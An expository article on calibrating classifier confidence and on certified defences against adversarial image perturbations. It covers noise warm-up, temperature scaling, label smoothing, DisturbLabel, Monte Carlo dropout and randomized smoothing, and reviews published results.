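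It is less clear why a good starting point should still matter at the end of training. Even after a network classifies all its training images correctly, its loss keeps falling as its scores grow, so training can push confidence towards 100% from any starting point. Cheon and Paik observe that in warmed-up networks, confidence and accuracy both start at 10% and rise together. If that is the whole explanation, an engineer could get the same start more easily by setting the weights of the last layer to zero, which gives every class the same score, and so a probability of 10%, for any input. The preprint compares the warm-up only with ordinary random weights, so it doesn't show whether noise does anything that zeros would not.

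#### Claims about hallucination

The press coverage made claims that went well beyond these experiments. KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say "I'm Not Sure"* (2026) linked overconfidence at the start of training to hallucination, in which a generative model produces plausible but false information. It also said the technique was expected to apply to the starting weights of "nearly all deep learning models". The Asia Business Daily's *When AI Should Say 'I Don't Know'* reported that warmed-up models were better at responding with "I do not know", and KUST Review wrote that the method "works across different AI systems".

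The networks in the preprint were small image classifiers that output only ten probabilities, so they had no way to output "I do not know". Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they used simple tasks and small networks and did not test the method in real applications. They are still confident that it would work in larger systems, since language models also produce probabilities.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The warm-up helped most when a network had few training images, whereas language models train on enormous amounts of text. Hallucination is also a different problem from miscalibrated token probabilities. Suppose a language model is asked where various people were born, and for each person it gives two places a probability of 50%, and each place turns out to be right half the time. The model is perfectly calibrated on these questions, but it will still pick one birthplace for each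 person and state it as a fact.

### Temperature scaling

The preprint doesn't compare the warm-up with temperature scaling, a standard remedy for overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one number, T, before the softmax step. T is the same temperature that controls randomness in a language model, but here it is used to correct confidence. Scores of 2 for "waterbird" and 0 for "landbird" normally give 88% and 12%. With T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0, which give 73% and 27%. With T = 0.5, they become 4 and 0, and the confidence rises to 98%.

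An engineer chooses T by running the network on labelled images it did not train on and finding the value that gives the lowest loss. Dividing every score by T, a positive number, never changes which score is largest, so the network's answers and accuracy stay the same.

Cheon and Paik argue that the extra steps in existing calibration methods take a lot of computation. This is a weak objection to temperature scaling, which fits one number and does not change the network. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) say in *Beyond Overconfidence* that it needs minimal computation. In their tests on ImageNet, it cut the ECE of the image model ConvNeXt from 9.4 points to 1.6, and that of a vision transformer from 3.8 to 2.1.

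A better objection is that the fitted temperature may be wrong for unfamiliar data. Hekler and colleagues tested the EVA model on images with increasingly severe damage. At the two most severe of five levels, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 points compared with no scaling. EVA had been underconfident on clean images, so the correction raised its confidence, which was the wrong change once the damage had made it less accurate.

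Temperature scaling also isn't designed to detect unfamiliar images. With two classes, it can't change the AUROC, because dividing every score by the same number leaves the images in the same order of confidence. So the warm-up could still be useful if its advantage on unfamiliar images holds up. A fair test would compare a warmed-up network with an ordinary one after temperature scaling, on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

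### Deliberately wrong labels

The warm-up gives random labels only to noise, and only at the start of training. *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) instead gives random labels to a small share of real images throughout training. Each time the program uses an image, there is a probability α that it replaces the label with one drawn at random from all the classes, including the right one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, an image therefore has its right label with probability 0.91 and each wrong label with probability 0.01. Because the program makes a new draw each time, an image with a wrong label usually has the right one the next time it is used.

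Label smoothing uses the same numbers without any randomness. It replaces the single correct class with a list of target probabilities. With smoothing of 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss becomes

−0.91 ln p(right) − 0.01 × (the sum of ln p over the nine wrong classes).

This is also the average loss under DisturbLabel. At each step, the program draws the right class with probability 0.91 and each wrong one with probability 0.01, and the loss is −ln p of the class it drew. Since the average losses are equal for every setting of the weights, the average gradients are equal too.

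Both methods limit how confident a network should become. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the score of the right class rises. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets, which happens when the right class's score is ln 91, or about 4.5, above the other scores. Raising it further increases the loss. The labels in KAIST's warm-up are the extreme case, with α = 1 and a target of 10% for every class.

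However, the engineer picks the limit, and it may not match the model's accuracy. A model that learns to give all its answers 91% confidence is still overconfident if only 70% of them are right, and underconfident if 99% are.

#### Same average, different results

DisturbLabel and label smoothing produce the same labels on average, but DisturbLabel performed better in Xie and colleagues' tests. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, it improved accuracy over ordinary training, while smoothing barely changed it. DisturbLabel reduced a small network's error on CIFAR-10 from 22.5% to 20.3%. Dropout alone reduced it to 19.4%, and dropout combined with DisturbLabel reduced it to 19.2%.

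DisturbLabel helped most when data were scarce. With only 600 training digits, it cut the error from 10.9% to 6.4%. By contrast, Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout didn't help with 500 digits, although they used a different network.

The difference between DisturbLabel and smoothing must come from the variation around the average. Smoothing pushes the network slightly towards every wrong class at each step, while DisturbLabel occasionally pushes it hard towards one wrong class and otherwise towards none. Xie and colleagues interpret DisturbLabel as an efficient way of averaging many networks trained on different sets of labels, much as dropout approximates an average of many networks with different units removed.

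The DisturbLabel paper reported error rates but not calibration, so the argument that the method lowers confidence rests on the formula. Label smoothing has more direct support because later researchers found that it can reduce overconfidence. *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization*, a 2021 follow-up to DisturbLabel, altered labels only where the network's prediction was already close to the label, on the hypothesis that these confident cases cause overfitting.

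### Random errors and human errors

Random label errors can be surprisingly harmless. Xie and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with α = 0.9, which makes about 81% of the labels in any step wrong, and it still got fewer than 2% of the test digits wrong. Because the errors are spread evenly, the right label is still the most common one for each image, appearing 19% of the time compared with 9% for any particular wrong label.

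Human errors are rarely spread so evenly. For example, annotators might mistake 55% of the huskies in a data set for wolves. Far fewer labels would be wrong than in the digit experiment, but "wolf" would be the prediction most likely to match the label on a picture of a husky. Training on more pictures labelled in the same way would only make the network more confident in the mistake.

On the other hand, people's mistakes can contain useful information, because people tend to confuse things that look alike. Anand and Krithivasan (2026), in *Human behavior alignment to improve the robustness of deep neural networks*, used these mistakes in a method called BrainTrain. They estimated how often people mistake each of 52 kinds of object for each of the others, using 48,689 responses from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, people saw a picture briefly and then picked which of two other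 pictures showed the same kind of object.

The network then trained on a weighted sum of two losses. The first, weighted 0.8, was the usual loss for the correct label. The second, weighted 0.2, was the average squared difference between the network's probabilities and the human ones for that kind of object. Anand and Krithivasan compared this method with uniform label smoothing, with label smoothing that gives more probability to related classes, and with noise-added training, in which some training images had salt-and-pepper noise. The table shows the percentage of test images each network got right at the highest level of each kind of damage.

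| Training | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Blur | Compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 47.1 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 88.4 |
| Uniform label smoothing | 33.1 | 31.9 | 46.0 | 66.6 |
| Class-based label smoothing | 31.3 | 28.6 | 40.2 | 68.4 |
| BrainTrain | 66.4 | 66.8 | 47.3 | 90.3 |
| Noise-added training | 96.1 | 96.3 | 94.3 | 100 |
| BrainTrain and noise-added training | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 100 |

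BrainTrain also cut the ECE on images with Gaussian noise by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1 compared with ordinary training. Uniform label smoothing lowered accuracy on three of the four kinds of damage, so softer labels alone don't make a network robust to damaged images.

The comparison has some weaknesses as evidence that human data helps. BrainTrain differs from label smoothing in both the form of its loss and its targets, and Anand and Krithivasan did not separate the two effects. Adding noise to the images also worked much better than adding human responses to the labels, although the networks given noisy images trained for 40 epochs instead of 6. Every network in the table classified all of the undamaged test images correctly, so the task was easy.

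Human responses are expensive to collect, so the researchers also tried replacing them with the confusions of a large vision transformer. On ImageNet, this improved a smaller network's accuracy on noisy images by only about 3%.

People can also state how unsure they are. The University of Cambridge's *How sure is sure?* describes a 2023 study of systems in which a person gives a model feedback, for example by saying whether a bird is red or orange. The researchers simulated uncertainty for pictures of digits and chest X-rays, and asked real people how certain they were about pictures of birds. Training on uncertain labels helped the models handle uncertain feedback, but performance fell quickly when real people provided the feedback. One of the researchers noted that people may be miscalibrated too, and a label marked "70% sure" is a good training target only if the person who gives it is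 right about 70% of the time at that level of certainty.

### Monte Carlo dropout

In Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, engineers leave dropout on at prediction time and run the same input through the network many times, each time with a different random set of units turned off. They use the average of the results as the prediction and the spread as a measure of uncertainty.

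Suppose a bird classifier gives "landbird" a score of 0, and two units each add 3 to the score for "waterbird". The full network's score is 6, which gives 99.8% confidence. With a dropout rate of 0.5, each unit contributes either 6 or 0 after rescaling, so the four equally likely masks give scores of 12, 6, 6 and 0. The average confidence is 87%.

For another image, one unit might add 9 while the other subtracts 3. The full network again scores 6 and is 99.8% confident, but the four masks give scores of 12, 18, −6 and 0, and the average confidence is only 63%. Monte Carlo dropout reveals that the units push the score in opposite directions, which the full network's output doesn't show.

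It can't reveal a mistake they agree on. If both units respond to water in the background, a landbird over water produces the same scores as a waterbird, and the confidence stays at 87%. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1, the first image's confidence rises from 87% to 99%, although the image and the network's weights are unchanged. For given weights, the estimate is also the same whether the network learned them from a hundred images or a million, though more evidence should normally reduce uncertainty.

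Critics have found similar problems in practice. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (Ni, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which dropout gave poorly calibrated uncertainty and detected unfamiliar inputs unreliably. It also cites a comparison of several kinds of dropout, in which the effect on calibration depended strongly on the dropout rate and the network's architecture and depth.

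Their own method uses random masks during training instead. They train a network normally, then freeze everything except the final classifier and retrain that part for a few epochs while randomly switching off some of its weights. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, this reduced a network's ECE from 4.11 points to 0.80. Using the masks only at prediction time also lowered confidence, but accuracy fell when they switched off more weights. The retrained network kept its accuracy because it had adapted to the masks.

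### Training on damaged images to be less certain

Monte Carlo dropout infers uncertainty from how much a network's own predictions differ. A more direct approach is to train a model on damaged images, lowering the target confidence as the damage increases. *Guided Uncertainty Learning Using a Post-Hoc Evidential Meta-Model* (Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou, 2025) does this with a method called GUIDE. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026 as *Gradual Uncertainty Refinement via Noise-Driven Curriculum*.

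GUIDE leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small second network, the meta-model, on its intermediate activations. It first traces which pixels and layers contributed most to the original network's predictions. It then makes a series of increasingly damaged copies of each training image by turning pixels black or white, mostly starting with the important ones. The meta-model trains mostly on clean or lightly damaged copies at first and mostly on heavily damaged ones later.

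The target for each copy depends on s, the intended share of damaged pixels, and on c, the probability that the original network still gives to the right class. These determine the amount of smoothing:

u = s × (1 − c²/2).

The target for the right class is 1 − u + u/K, where K is the number of classes, and each wrong class gets u/K. This is label smoothing with u in place of α, so the amount of smoothing varies from image to image. Suppose there are ten classes and half the pixels are damaged. If the original network still gives the right class a probability of 80%, then u is 0.34 and the target is 69%. If it gives the right class only 10%, the target falls to 55%. When all the pixels are damaged and c is 10%, the target is about 10%.

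The meta-model produces a positive number for each class, representing the evidence for that class. Each class's share of the total is its probability, and the total measures how much evidence there is. Evidence of 2 and 2 gives two classes 50% each, as does evidence of 200 and 200, but the model has little evidence in the first case and strong evidence for an even split in the second. An ordinary softmax output of 50% and 50% can't distinguish these cases.

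Barker and colleagues report headline figures of about 77% for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and about 80% for detecting adversarial examples, with no loss of performance on familiar data. They tested several pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image sets and several kinds of attack. The result on unfamiliar images is more interesting, because a sharp photograph of an unknown object looks nothing like a familiar image with missing pixels. There is more reason for caution about the result on attacks, since an attacker who knows about the meta-model can search for changes that fool both networks.

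### Underconfidence in newer models

Cheon and Paik argue that miscalibration is inevitable as networks become more complex. Results for large image models are more mixed. According to Hekler and colleagues, Guo and colleagues found systematic overconfidence in the leading networks of 2017, and many later studies agreed. But when Hekler's team tested six models on ImageNet, the three newer ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4 percentage points. If it was underconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77%.

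These models were trained on far more data and with stronger regularization than Cheon and Paik's small networks. Methods that reduce overconfidence may have made them underconfident. Label smoothing of 0.1 with 1,000 classes sets a target of about 90%, even for an image that the model could classify with near certainty. Ni and colleagues note that mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, can also cause underconfidence when the blending is strong. But a comparison of six finished models can't separate the effect of regularization from those of architecture and data.

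Underconfidence partly protected the newer models from miscalibration on unfamiliar images. Image damage tends to reduce accuracy more than confidence, so it made the older models more overconfident and brought the newer ones closer to good calibration. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test photographs, the ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older models and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones. Lowering ConvNeXt's confidence further would worsen its calibration on ordinary images, so engineers need to measure whether a model is overconfident or underconfident before adding noise to correct it.

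The results on ImageNet also don't carry over reliably to other kinds of image. Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to four sets of medical images, including X-rays and ultrasound scans. On these images, convolutional networks of both the older and newer generations were better calibrated than transformers.

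## Randomized smoothing of classifiers

Randomized smoothing uses a classifier's performance under random noise to prove that small deliberate attacks can't change its answer. Like Monte Carlo dropout, it runs the classifier on the same input many times at prediction time, but it adds the noise to the input and takes a majority vote. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much the input can change before the result of the vote might change.

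The original network is called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier would give most often over all possible noisy copies of the image. Each copy has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s added to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote over a limited number of copies only estimates the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof covers only the vote, so an attacker may still be able to fool the base classifier when it runs just once on an image.

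### The certified radius

The proof measures the distance between two images by squaring the change in every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Suppose that the base classifier gives its most common answer on a share pA of noisy copies, and the runner-up on a share pB. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image closer than

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB)).

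Here z is the inverse normal distribution function, so z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

With s = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. With a more lopsided vote, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R rises to about 1.16. More noise also increases R if the shares stay the same, but they usually change because the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier copies.

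Cohen and colleagues explain that an attacker limited to a distance of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each, on the usual 0-to-255 scale for pixel values.

The certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the change is smaller than R, the original image lies within R of the altered one, so the smoothed classifier gives both the same answer.

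### Why a small change can't overturn the vote

The proof uses only the vote shares and assumes nothing else about the network. Suppose there are two classes, the base classifier answers "waterbird" on 90% of noisy copies, and an attacker moves the image a distance d in some direction. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Copies ahead of the original image become more likely and copies behind it less likely. At a point t ahead of the original, the probability density changes by a factor of

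exp((td − d²/2)/s²).

This factor depends only on t and grows with it. The worst base classifier therefore puts all of its wrong answers as far as possible in the direction of the attack, beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Since 10% of the original noisy copies must lie beyond the boundary, the boundary is s × z(0.9), or 0.64, from the original image. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, 75% of the copies still fall on the correct side. The vote ties only when the image has moved 0.64 and reached the boundary. Any other base classifier with the same vote shares does at least as well.

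With more than two classes, the worst case also places the inputs that get the runner-up answer as far as possible in the direction of the shift. The top answer's share then falls to Φ(z(pA) − d/s) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(z(pB) + d/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the inverse of z. The two shares are equal when d = R, and solving for R gives the formula.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so noise with s = 0.5 typically moves the image a distance of about 194, or 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. But the noise is spread over every direction, and its standard deviation in the direction the attacker chooses is only 0.5.

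Earlier proofs gave smaller radii. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) recounts that Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how noise limits what a program's output can reveal about its input. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that follows from the vote shares alone. For any larger change, some base classifier with the same shares would produce a different winning class. A particular neural network may withstand larger changes, but proving this requires knowing more about the network than its vote shares. For a two-class linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the boundary between the classes.

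### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to predict a class and another, which takes more computation, to certify the prediction.

The program classifies n noisy copies of the input and compares the counts of the two most common classes. It abstains if the lead could plausibly be due to chance. With 100 copies split between two classes and an error rate of 0.1%, the winner needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet photographs with s = 0.25, the program abstained on 12% of images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can use a change slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to a tie, which makes the program abstain.

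Certification has three steps:

1. The program classifies 100 noisy copies and takes the most common class as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh copies and counts the votes for the candidate. Reusing the first batch would bias the count, because a class that wins a small sample has often been lucky in it.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on pA, a number that has at most a 0.1% chance of exceeding the true value. If the bound is above 50%, the program returns the candidate and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

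To calculate the radius, the program assumes that the runner-up gets all the remaining probability, which simplifies the formula to R = s × z(pA). Suppose s = 0.5 and the candidate gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. The bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. With 90 votes out of 100, the bound falls to 0.775 and the radius to 0.38, but the certificate takes a thousandth of the computation.

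The simplification can also understate the radius when several classes share the remaining votes. If pA is 0.6 and pB is 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.27 at s = 0.5, while the simplified one gives 0.13. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) presents confidence intervals for several classes that recover some of the lost radius without running the network more times.

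The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the true pA may be slightly below 1. A class with probability p wins all n votes with probability pⁿ, so at an error rate of α the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). With 100,000 unanimous votes and a 0.1% error rate, the bound is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8 times s. At the same error rate, the cap is 1.5 times s with 100 copies, 3.2 times s with 10,000 and 4.3 times s with a million, so very large radii are impractical.

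The attacker may know the network, its weights and the amount of noise, but not the random draws the program will make later. An attacker who knew those draws could look for a change to the input that causes a misclassification under them. The program therefore needs fresh noise for each input.

### The first results on ImageNet

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy copies because its training images included nothing like them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifier, a ResNet-50, on images with the same level of noise they planned to use for the vote.

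They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. These were strong results in 2019, when no other kind of certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Other methods had to trace the effects of a change to the input through every layer of the network, which was feasible only for smaller networks.

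Even so, a small change by an attacker was enough to put half the images outside the guarantee. The smoothed classifiers were also less accurate on unaltered images. The one with the best result at radius 0.5 got 67% of these right, and the one with the best result at radius 3.0 got 44%.

### Removing the noise before classifying

In 2020, Salman and colleagues introduced denoised smoothing, which puts a second network in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the added noise. The proof still applies because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier can together be treated as the base classifier. They trained their own denoisers and reached a certified accuracy of 33% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, less than Cohen and colleagues had achieved without a denoiser.

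Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a much better denoiser, a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to recover images from noisy versions, and image generators apply them repeatedly to turn pure noise into a picture. Carlini and colleagues combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, BEiT, without retraining either. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method.

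The diffusion model ran only once per copy. Running it in many small steps normally adds a little fresh noise at each step, and the model fills the gaps with sharp details that weren't in the original. The result looks more realistic but may show a different object. A single step gives a blurry picture that is mostly faithful to the original. The fresh noise seems to cause much of the problem with multiple steps. In a test on CIFAR-10 with s = 1.0, a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy from 35.8% to 53.8%, although it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

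Training the diffusion model on many noise levels also made it better at denoising images at any one level. At a noise level of s = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier recognized 60.1% of images when the denoiser had been trained only at that level, and 72.3% when it had been trained on the full range.

#### Results since 2025

A denoiser never estimates the noise perfectly, so each denoised copy is the original image plus an error. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to be robust to the worst of these errors. For each training image, they drew some noise, adjusted it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained the classifier on the result.

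The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. The second row gives the best earlier result at each radius, taken from several methods that use a specially trained base classifier.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best specially trained models by 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
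| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

Carlini and colleagues write that they beat the specially trained models on ImageNet up to a radius of 2. Their own table shows them clearly ahead only at 0.5 and 1.0, slightly behind at 1.5 and 2.0, and well behind at 3.0. They think the diffusion model adds content that wasn't in the original image when the noise is very heavy, which may explain the poor result at 3.0.

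The 2025 results look better at every radius, but they come from only 100 images, compared with 1,000 for Carlini and colleagues, so each has a standard error of four to five points. Hedayatnia and colleagues also trained a classifier on denoised images without searching for the worst noise, which provides a safer comparison. The search added five to seven points at most radii, but only one at a radius of 2.0.

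### Accuracy and noise level

The engineer has to choose how much noise to use, and no single level works well for both small and large changes, as Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet results show. The column for radius 0 gives the share of unaltered images that the smoothed classifier got right.

| Noise s | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
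| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

BEiT alone is 88.6% accurate, so protection at the highest noise level lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost 29 points. The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which with 10,000 copies is 3.2 times s, or 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 for the three noise levels. The classifier may well withstand larger changes, but this vote isn't enough to prove it.

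Using more noise for images that can tolerate it is an obvious way to improve smoothing, but the proof compares the original and altered images under the same noise level, s. If the program chooses s based on the image, an attacker's change may also change s. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that certificates from such methods may be unsound.

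*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by smoothing twice. One smoothed model chooses the noise level and certifies how far an attacker can move the image without changing that choice. A second smoothed model classifies the image at the chosen level. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and their probabilities of error add up. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 was 15 to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that varied the noise. Prediction took about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The reported gains on ImageNet were 8.6% at radius 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5.

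### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a 2018 graphics card. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 images in the standard test set at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Producing an answer without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Larger models take longer for both tasks. Carlini and colleagues' combined denoiser and classifier took 1.5 seconds per image on a newer data-centre GPU, processing 32 at a time.

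The amount of computation matters most for devices such as robots and cars, which have to decide quickly with little computing power. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues run the network once and estimate mathematically how noise would change its scores. They then draw random samples from a simple distribution over the class probabilities, which takes far less work than running the network again. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices, and their method doesn't require training the classifier on noise.

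However, their estimate treats most of the network as linear near the image. This is accurate for small noise but may not be for the larger noise that large radii require. Lin and colleagues give a theoretical justification for their certificates, but a confidence bound computed from the approximate distribution accounts only for sampling error, not for errors in the approximation.

Another way to save computation is to accept a weaker guarantee. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the full certificate with a faster test, such as whether the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using a small set of unlabelled images like those the system will face. In their ImageNet experiment, they set the threshold so that, on average, an attack could change the answer and still pass the test on at most 5%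 of future inputs.

| Method, at radius 0.14 | Inputs approved | Runs to certify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard smoothing | 70.1% | 1,950 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 1 |
| Cheap test, then standard smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 779 on average |

All three methods also used 50 runs to choose the answer, so the one-run test alone took 51 runs in total. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that computing a full certificate for every input is wasteful because most inputs are not attacks. But their guarantee holds only on average over future inputs, so the errors could all fall on one class, such as stop signs, which an attacker could then target. The radius of 0.14 is also much smaller than those in the earlier tables.

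### What a small radius leaves out

A certified radius that sounds large may allow only a tiny change to each pixel. If an attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, each value moves by a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Researchers often study attackers who may alter every value by up to a fixed amount. If the limit is 8 steps, such an attacker can move the image a distance of 12.2, about four times the largest radius in the ImageNet results above.

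This problem grows with the number of values. To guarantee that the vote survives a change of size e in each of D values, the radius must be at least e × √D. Higher resolution partly makes up for this because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, larger images stay recognizable under more noise. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, averaging each block of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. The image can therefore tolerate four times as much noise, and the radius can be four times larger. But √D is also four times larger, so the guarantee for each value is no better than before.

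Many ordinary changes to an image are far outside any certified radius. Swapping the background of a Waterbirds picture might change half its pixel values by 0.3 each, which is a distance of 82. Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting it sideways can also change many pixels, although a person would hardly notice.

A certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. Like Monte Carlo dropout, the vote can't reveal a consistent mistake, so a wrong answer that wins on nearly every noisy copy gets a large certified radius. Certified accuracy excludes wrong answers, but computing it requires the correct labels, which aren't available when the system is in use.

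### Text and other kinds of data

The method also works with non-Gaussian noise and with data other than pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) presents a general version and uses it to defend against attackers who flip labels in the training data. This version works with any noise that makes the noisy versions of two similar inputs overlap by an amount one can calculate.

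Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so the size of an attack on text is the number of tokens that the attacker replaces, inserts or deletes. The noise can consist of hiding tokens at random. Suppose a program hides each word of a review with probability 90%, has a classifier label the rest positive or negative, and repeats this many times. An attacker who replaces one word can affect only the 10% of copies that show it. If "positive" won with 75% of the votes, it still gets at least 65%. With two replaced words, at least one is visible in 19% of copies, so "positive" keeps at least 56%. With three, its share could fall to 48%, which is not a majority, so the certificate covers up to two replaced words.

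As with images, smoothing lowers accuracy, because the classifier has to classify a review from a tenth of its words, and the guarantee covers only a few changes. Replacing two words can also change a review's meaning, since a single "not" can reverse a sentence, and the classifier's answer should then change too.

Insertions and deletions reverse each other. If an attacker may have inserted words, the original text is the received text with some words deleted, so the program must certify its answer against deletions, as Zargarbashi and colleagues explain.

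Smoothing is also harder to apply to language models because they usually write free text. Two sensible replies to the same question rarely match word for word, so there may be no majority. Smoothing applies more directly when a model picks from a short list, such as "harmful" and "harmless", or when a second program sorts its replies into categories. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the method to models that take both images and text, and analyses how much the radius shrinks when the vote uses fewer samples. Reducing the number of samples saves more computation for these models because each sample requires running a much larger model.

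## Random defences for image classifiers and why many failed

Randomized smoothing comes with a proof, but researchers have also proposed many random defences without one. These defences change the image or the network at random each time the classifier runs, in the hope of making attacks harder. Pin-Yu Chen, who helped to design one of them, explains in TechTalks' *How randomness can protect neural networks against adversarial attacks* that an attacker can keep searching for an alteration that fools a fixed model, but the same alteration has to work on all the variations of a random model. Two of the best-known defences of this kind failed completely once researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

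### A game with two classifiers

A simple game shows why it is reasonable to hope that random defences work. Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both recognize a picture of a waterbird, and an attacker can alter the picture in one of two ways.

| | Alteration 1 | Alteration 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier A | wrong | right |
| Classifier B | right | wrong |

A defender who always uses the same classifier scores 0, because the attacker picks the alteration that fools it (1 for A, 2 for B). The defender can instead flip a fair coin to choose between A and B after the attacker has picked an alteration. Either alteration then fools the classifier only half the time, so the defender scores 1/2. A biased coin does worse, because if the defender uses A with probability q, the score is 1 − q under alteration 1 and q under alteration 2, and the attacker picks the alteration with the lower score.

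*Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) starts from a game between attacker and defender in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such a game is generally random, as in rock paper scissors.

The coin helps only if the attacker has to choose an alteration before the coin is flipped and no alteration fools both classifiers. If a third alteration fools both, the defender scores 0 with or without the coin. Repeated tries also weaken the defence. An attacker who can submit the same altered picture five times, with a new flip each time, has a 97% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

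### Random padding and random pruning

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized the image. (This is not the DisturbLabel team.) Their program resizes a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position on a black square of 331 by 331. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each photograph. The networks needed no retraining and still correctly classified 97% to 99% of the photographs they had classified correctly without the defence.

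Shifting an image by a single pixel can undo an attack. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues allowed only four positions, one pixel apart, and designed the alterations to fool the Inception-v3 network at three of them. When the images were in the fourth position, the network still classified 70% of them correctly under one strong attack and 97% under another.

In a 2017 competition, the team combined the defence with adversarial training, in which a network trains on adversarial examples, and came second of 107 entries. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also records this result. Adversarial training alone came 56th. But every entry faced the same altered images, so the ranking doesn't show how well the defence works against an attack designed for it.

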